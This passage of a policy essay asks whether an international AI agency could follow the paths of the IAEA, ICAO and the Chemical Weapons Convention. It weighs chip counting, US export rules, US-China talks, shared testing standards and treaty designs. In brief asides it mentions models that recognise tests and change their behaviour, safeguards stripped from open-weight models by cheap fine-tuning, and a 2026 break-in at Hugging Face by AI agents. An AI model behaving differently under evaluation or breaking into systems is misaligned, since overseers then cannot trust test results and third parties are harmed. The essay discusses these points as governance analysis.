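Six conditions helped earlier agencies to grow. Inspectors could measure some of what the agencies regulated, such as the uranium and plutonium that the IAEA dealt with. Governments could penalize a country that neglected its duties, for example by refusing Thai airlines new flights when Thailand neglected its safety inspections. The strongest states backed the agencies. Both superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American troops protected the founding members of the European Community. Most of the work, such as exchanging mail and lighting runways, was fairly remote from military rivalry. Engineers largely agreed on what good practice was. The agencies also had decades to recover from failures, as the IAEA did after Iraq.

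No agency had all six. The IAEA has worked in the middle of a military rivalry since 1957, and the ILO had a century to develop but no market it could close. The list comes from a handful of agencies that survived, so these are advantages rather than requirements, and an agency might do without one or two. An AI agency would begin with several of them in partial form.

### Can inspectors count AI?

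Critics of the nuclear comparison usually start with the difficulty of inspecting AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many uses, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. They conclude that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI.

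The objection slightly overstates the importance of uranium's traces. Iraq's secret workshops were full of such traces in the 1980s, and inspectors missed them because they had no right to look. The IAEA needed both detectable traces and permission to search for them, and the permission took much longer to get.

Belfield replies that inspectors can count the hardware the software needs. He thinks the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce. A government would struggle to hide that from satellites. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium, because they come in whole units with serial numbers and, unlike plutonium, don't get stuck in pipes.

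It is harder to say what the count means. The IAEA has assumed for decades that 8 kg of plutonium could make a bomb, and the physics has not changed. The amount of computing that a given ability requires keeps shrinking. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years:

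10²⁶ ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 8) = 1.25 × 10²⁵

Belfield's rising threshold makes sense if the main danger is the newest model, whose abilities nobody yet knows. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, the threshold should fall, and the agency would have to watch more developers every year. Belfield acknowledges his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

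An AI agency would also have difficulty controlling copies. A trained model is a file of numbers called *weights*, and an *open-weight* model is one whose developer has published that file. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. He also cites an experiment in which researchers stripped a model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. No agency could police training on so small a scale. A bomb design can be copied too, but it does nothing without plutonium, whereas smaller open-weight models run on an ordinary computer.

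Gomes thinks restrictions on open models mostly push people to places without oversight. He would build the checks into chips, which would produce a signed record of their work and limit any large job that lacked one. He wants an international body with functions like the IAEA's to run the system. His evidence also shows that chip controls can be evaded on a large scale. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Chips already sold would not have the new features, so his system would take years to cover most of the world's computing.

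Testing the models themselves is the weakest of the proposed checks. Rost argues that when a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, full access to its weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. IAEA inspectors don't face this difficulty, because plutonium doesn't change in response to being inspected.

With access, inspectors could therefore probably tell whether anyone was training a very large new model in a known data centre, but they couldn't find copies of an old one. This makes inspection much better suited to enforcing a limit on new training than a ban on misuse.

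### Chips as the price of staying out

A new American rule shows what the threat of losing chips can do. Since 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such a customer.

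The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 750 chips would need this long to reach Belfield's threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

A Chinese developer that stays under the limit at one data centre cannot train a frontier model there. It could rent capacity at several, but BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads, and a training run spread over sites that don't share them would be very slow.

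VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports early signs that the rule hurts Chinese companies. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) One source told Reuters that Zhipu, whose next model was already late, might not release it until 2027. A person familiar with its rival Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. These estimates came from unnamed people within two weeks of the rule taking effect, but they fit what analysts expected.

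But the United States withholds chips based on where a company is headquartered. Under this rule, a Chinese developer that opened its laboratory to every inspector would need the same licence as one that refused. Similarly, obeying ICAO after 2022 would not have restored Russian airlines' Western routes. A penalty encourages compliance only if complying ends it, so an AI agency could use access to chips to enforce its rules, as ICAO's members use landing rights, only if the United States promised to sell chips to a rival that passed inspection.

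Washington has moved slightly towards selling chips to China, for other reasons. It lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was building its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the threat to withhold American chips will lose much of its force before any agency exists to use it. China can also retaliate. When the United States widened its export restrictions in September 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved their measures.

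A club of chip suppliers has started to form. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among them. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement depends on five producers, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are not on that list. The declaration also aims to protect technology from rivals, while an agency's members would need to agree on when to share it.

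Gomes cites research that found AI chips in the public cloud services of only 30 countries. The others might accept inspection in return for computing power and training, as poorer countries accepted IAEA inspection in return for nuclear assistance. But hardly any of them has a frontier developer to inspect. Homi Bhabha complained in the 1950s that the IAEA's inspections would fall on countries that needed help and spare those that did not. An AI agency that relied on trading help for inspection would have the same fault.

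### What Washington and Beijing want

Any agency for frontier AI needs at least the tolerance of the United States and China, where the leading developers are. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He met Xi Jinping the same day, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) says they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. At the White House the next day Trump called them "joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

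Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's account of the meeting includes a promise to keep AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, also without creating a way to check compliance.

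Trump's statements in Shenzhen and Washington are compatible because he rejects a world body with power over American companies but is willing to make a deal with one other government. China's public position is nearly the reverse. It founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July, and its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join just before the summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The number of signatories has since risen from 29 to 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian business site Klerk.ru. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29, and suggests that the organisation could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority.

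China favours international bodies but rejects the chip controls that would give an agency force. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the chip rule and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The United States has the chips that could reward compliance, but it rejects a global regulator. Nobody has tested whether China would admit inspectors. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad aims for WAICO, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and inspection is not among them.

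The hope that an AI agency could gain authority this way rests on the history of nuclear inspection. The Soviet Union opposed safeguards until 1963, then supported them because it feared a West German bomb. The United States and China could come to share a similar fear, that criminals or terrorists will get hold of a model that can attack power grids. As a first step, they agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side, and they are almost identical except for what they call the technology.

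But the two governments disagree about who the dangerous third parties are. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers are using them, so Washington would have to make the agreement with the government it sees as the attackers' supplier. The timing is also poor. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of safety talks had probably narrowed after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation once the new Congress meets in January.

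AI is closely tied to military rivalry. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the chip rule. Governments do not set technical standards, such as those for runway lights, in this way. ICAO avoids military rivalry because the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, and Trager's plan for certifying states would likewise leave out armed forces. But the same AI model can write software for a bank and for an army, so civil and military AI are harder to separate than airliners and bombers. If military data centres were exempt, a government could train any model in one of them while inspectors correctly reported that all the others were in order.

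### Tests that everyone accepts

Delegates to the 1944 Chicago aviation conference drafted rules on most technical subjects within weeks because aviation had used similar methods of flying, signalling and mapping for years. AI developers have no such common practice for safety. A minimum flying height means the same thing in every country, but a safety test score depends on who wrote the questions, how long the testers spent and what tools they gave the model.

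Mitrany's approach looks most promising here. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its testing software so that other institutes can run the same tests. According to AISI, it agreed in May 2026 with its Australian counterpart to work on best practice and share findings. If twenty institutes use the same methods, those methods will serve as something like a treaty's technical annex, without the treaty, and a government that ignored them would find other regulators reluctant to accept its assurances.

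Separately, the American companies that signed September's White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company chooses its own auditor, but common standards could still emerge, since a few auditing firms working for all the signatories would probably ask them the same questions.

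Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from other regulators. One of their models is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines products before they go on sale. Rost's grades partly support this choice. He rates the FDA's accountability as strong because it publishes its reasons and can withdraw a product. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, but none uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, so its record provides little evidence about frontier models. Their other suggestion, the International Telecommunication Union, revises its radio regulations at a conference every three or four years, which is a long time in AI.

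### Forty years against four months

The IAEA's members adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, forty years after the agency's Statute came into force. ICAO began auditing all its members in 1999, about 55 years after the Chicago conference of 1944. Both agencies spent much of that time learning what they were unable to monitor.

AISI estimates how fast AI is moving with a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model can complete alone, measured by how long they take a human expert. A horizon of one hour at 80 per cent reliability means that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take an expert an hour. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models it tested afterwards did substantially better than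 either trend predicted, so four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent pace. The choice of figure makes a large difference over two years, which is less time than governments usually take to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 | 8 times | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.1 | about 34 times | about 34 hours |
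| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | 64 hours |

On the fastest of these, if models can now do tasks that take an expert an hour, then by the time a treaty came into force they would be able to do tasks that take an expert more than a week and a half.

The measure has limits. AISI's tests cover a narrow set of cybersecurity tasks, and a model that finds a flaw in a test system may still fail against a company with alert defenders. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the February estimate also assumes a cap on how much text the model may process in each attempt. AISI says it is unclear whether the two newest models mark a faster trend. The estimate nearly halved in three months and could move again in either direction, so it is a poor basis for a forty-year projection.

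An agency's work also does not get harder in proportion to the length of the tasks that models can complete. If governments require developers to report every escape from a test environment within three days, the rule is as useful for a model that can complete week-long tasks as for one limited to hour-long tasks. Anything that depends on a particular level of ability, such as a set of test questions or a threshold in a treaty, does go out of date.

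Agencies can also move faster than the IAEA's forty years suggest. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention through the IAEA that requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They adopted it that September, and it came into force in October. Governments agreed quickly because the convention required them to share information but left decisions about reactors to each of them. It took six years to give inspectors new rights after Iraq, even though the great powers agreed.

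### Ways round the time problem

One option is to agree now on strong powers that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. For example, twenty governments could sign a treaty that lets inspectors enter any large data centre once a model, working alone, breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's network in three out of ten attempts. The governments would give up nothing when they signed. The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and extra duties follow without a new vote, although this threshold is based on the amount of computing and does not directly measure ability.

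Such a treaty combines the two schools fairly evenly. Like a federal constitution, it gets everyone's consent beforehand and writes down the limits of the power. As Mitrany wanted, the power arrives only when it is needed. The Treaty of Rome, signed in 1957, did something similar, but its trigger was a date rather than an AI ability. It set January 1966 for the move to more majority voting, and de Gaulle's boycott began six months earlier. A government can regret what its predecessor signed, and the pressure to back out will be greatest just before the power takes effect.

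The drafters could make backing out harder. A panel of testers from several institutes could declare that a model had crossed the threshold, and the declaration would stand unless most members objected within a month. ICAO's standards likewise take effect unless most members object. Another option comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them without fresh ratification. They have done this several times, nearly always by consensus, and they also restrict trade in these gases with countries outside the treaty. But an AI model might behave differently while being tested, a problem chemists did not face when they measured the ozone layer.

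Others expect authority to grow after an accident, as it did after Chernobyl and Iraq. This is closest to Mitrany, since people feel a need and governments meet it, but Spinelli also counted on disaster to make a federation possible. Both would have wanted plans ready in advance. But the accident must be alarming enough to change minds, small enough to survive, and clear enough in its cause for blame to be assigned. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led to a scientists' letter, a voluntary accord and a declaration, but so far no international body has gained any power from it. A shock can also lead governments to act outside the existing agency, as when India's nuclear test led the exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A treaty change may also arrive too late even when everyone wants it. ICAO's members adopted the ban on shooting at airliners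 in 1984, the year after the Korean airliner was destroyed, but it didn't come into force until 1998 because too few of them had ratified it.

A third possibility is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began this way, when the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1967 and other governments bargained over them. For AI, a better model might be the agreement on incidents at sea that the American and Soviet navies made in 1972. It set rules for ships and aircraft that came too close to each other, and officers from both sides met every year to review incidents, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Britain and several other countries later made similar agreements with Moscow. The incident channel of September 2026 could grow this way if engineers from both countries used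 it for real cases.

Like the functionalists, this route starts with a small shared task that both sides need done. Like the American federalists of 1787, it starts without waiting for everyone, but it has no common legislature or court, so each government remains free to leave. It also looks the easiest to begin, because both governments have announced its start. Its drawback is that two governments would write rules for everyone and could exempt themselves, as the five nuclear powers largely did. For the last of his proposals, a joint project to train frontier models, Belfield prefers the opposite order, in which the United States would start with its allies and leave agreements with adversaries to the final stage.

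The remaining choice is to give an agency all its powers at once by treaty. The Atomic Development Authority and the superintelligence ban of Scher and colleagues are both plans of this kind, combining the single task of functionalism with the founding grant of power of federalism. Of the agencies governments have built, only the one created by the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes close. Its inspectors could enter private chemical plants from the beginning, and any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member may not refuse. The United States, Russia and China all belong, and inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared.

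So governments can accept deep inspection without decades of practice. But they negotiated in Geneva for more than ten years, and before they finished, the two countries with the largest stocks had agreed to destroy most of them. No member has ever used the right to demand an inspection, even when it suspected another of cheating. Governments gave up poison gas partly because their generals had little use for it. Trump calls AI "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution", and leaders who believe that will want a great deal in return for giving up any of the technology.

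### Could a weak agency do harm?

Some people who want strong controls would rather have no agency than a weak one. They fear that once governments have set up an agency, voters will think someone is dealing with the problem, and politicians will have an excuse to do nothing more. Companies might encourage this, since they can point to the agency when a parliament proposes a law with penalties.

The history of nuclear testing gives this fear some support. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, after years of protest about radioactive fallout. The protests faded, and the two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A ban on all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

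Experiments on climate policy have found a similar effect in individuals. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019) that support for the tax was lower among people who could also choose a painless measure, signing households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers think the painless measure gave people false hope that they could avoid the costly one. An AI agency that only publishes reports is a similarly painless measure, though nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI.

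Defenders reply that a weak agency trains the people a strong one will need. The test ban also supports this side. In 1976, twenty years before governments agreed on a full ban, they set up a group of seismologists in Geneva to work out how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The group ran worldwide trials of exchanging data between stations, and its methods became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty. That system detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though the treaty had not come into force.

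Iraq's case supports both sides. The IAEA's clean reports before 1991 falsely reassured other governments, yet the Security Council chose it to dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme because it had inspectors and laboratories. An AI agency that starts by comparing tests and collecting incident reports could likewise mislead people for years and still be the only body ready to act when governments wanted one.

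Much depends on whether the agency is frank about what it cannot check. Hagmann and his colleagues found that the easy measure stopped reducing support for the tax when they told people how little the measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. An AI agency could similarly disclose its limits by opening every report with a list of the companies that had refused it access and the models it had not tested. Grossi did something similar in November, when he told the IAEA's Board how many kilograms of Iran's uranium his inspectors could not account for.
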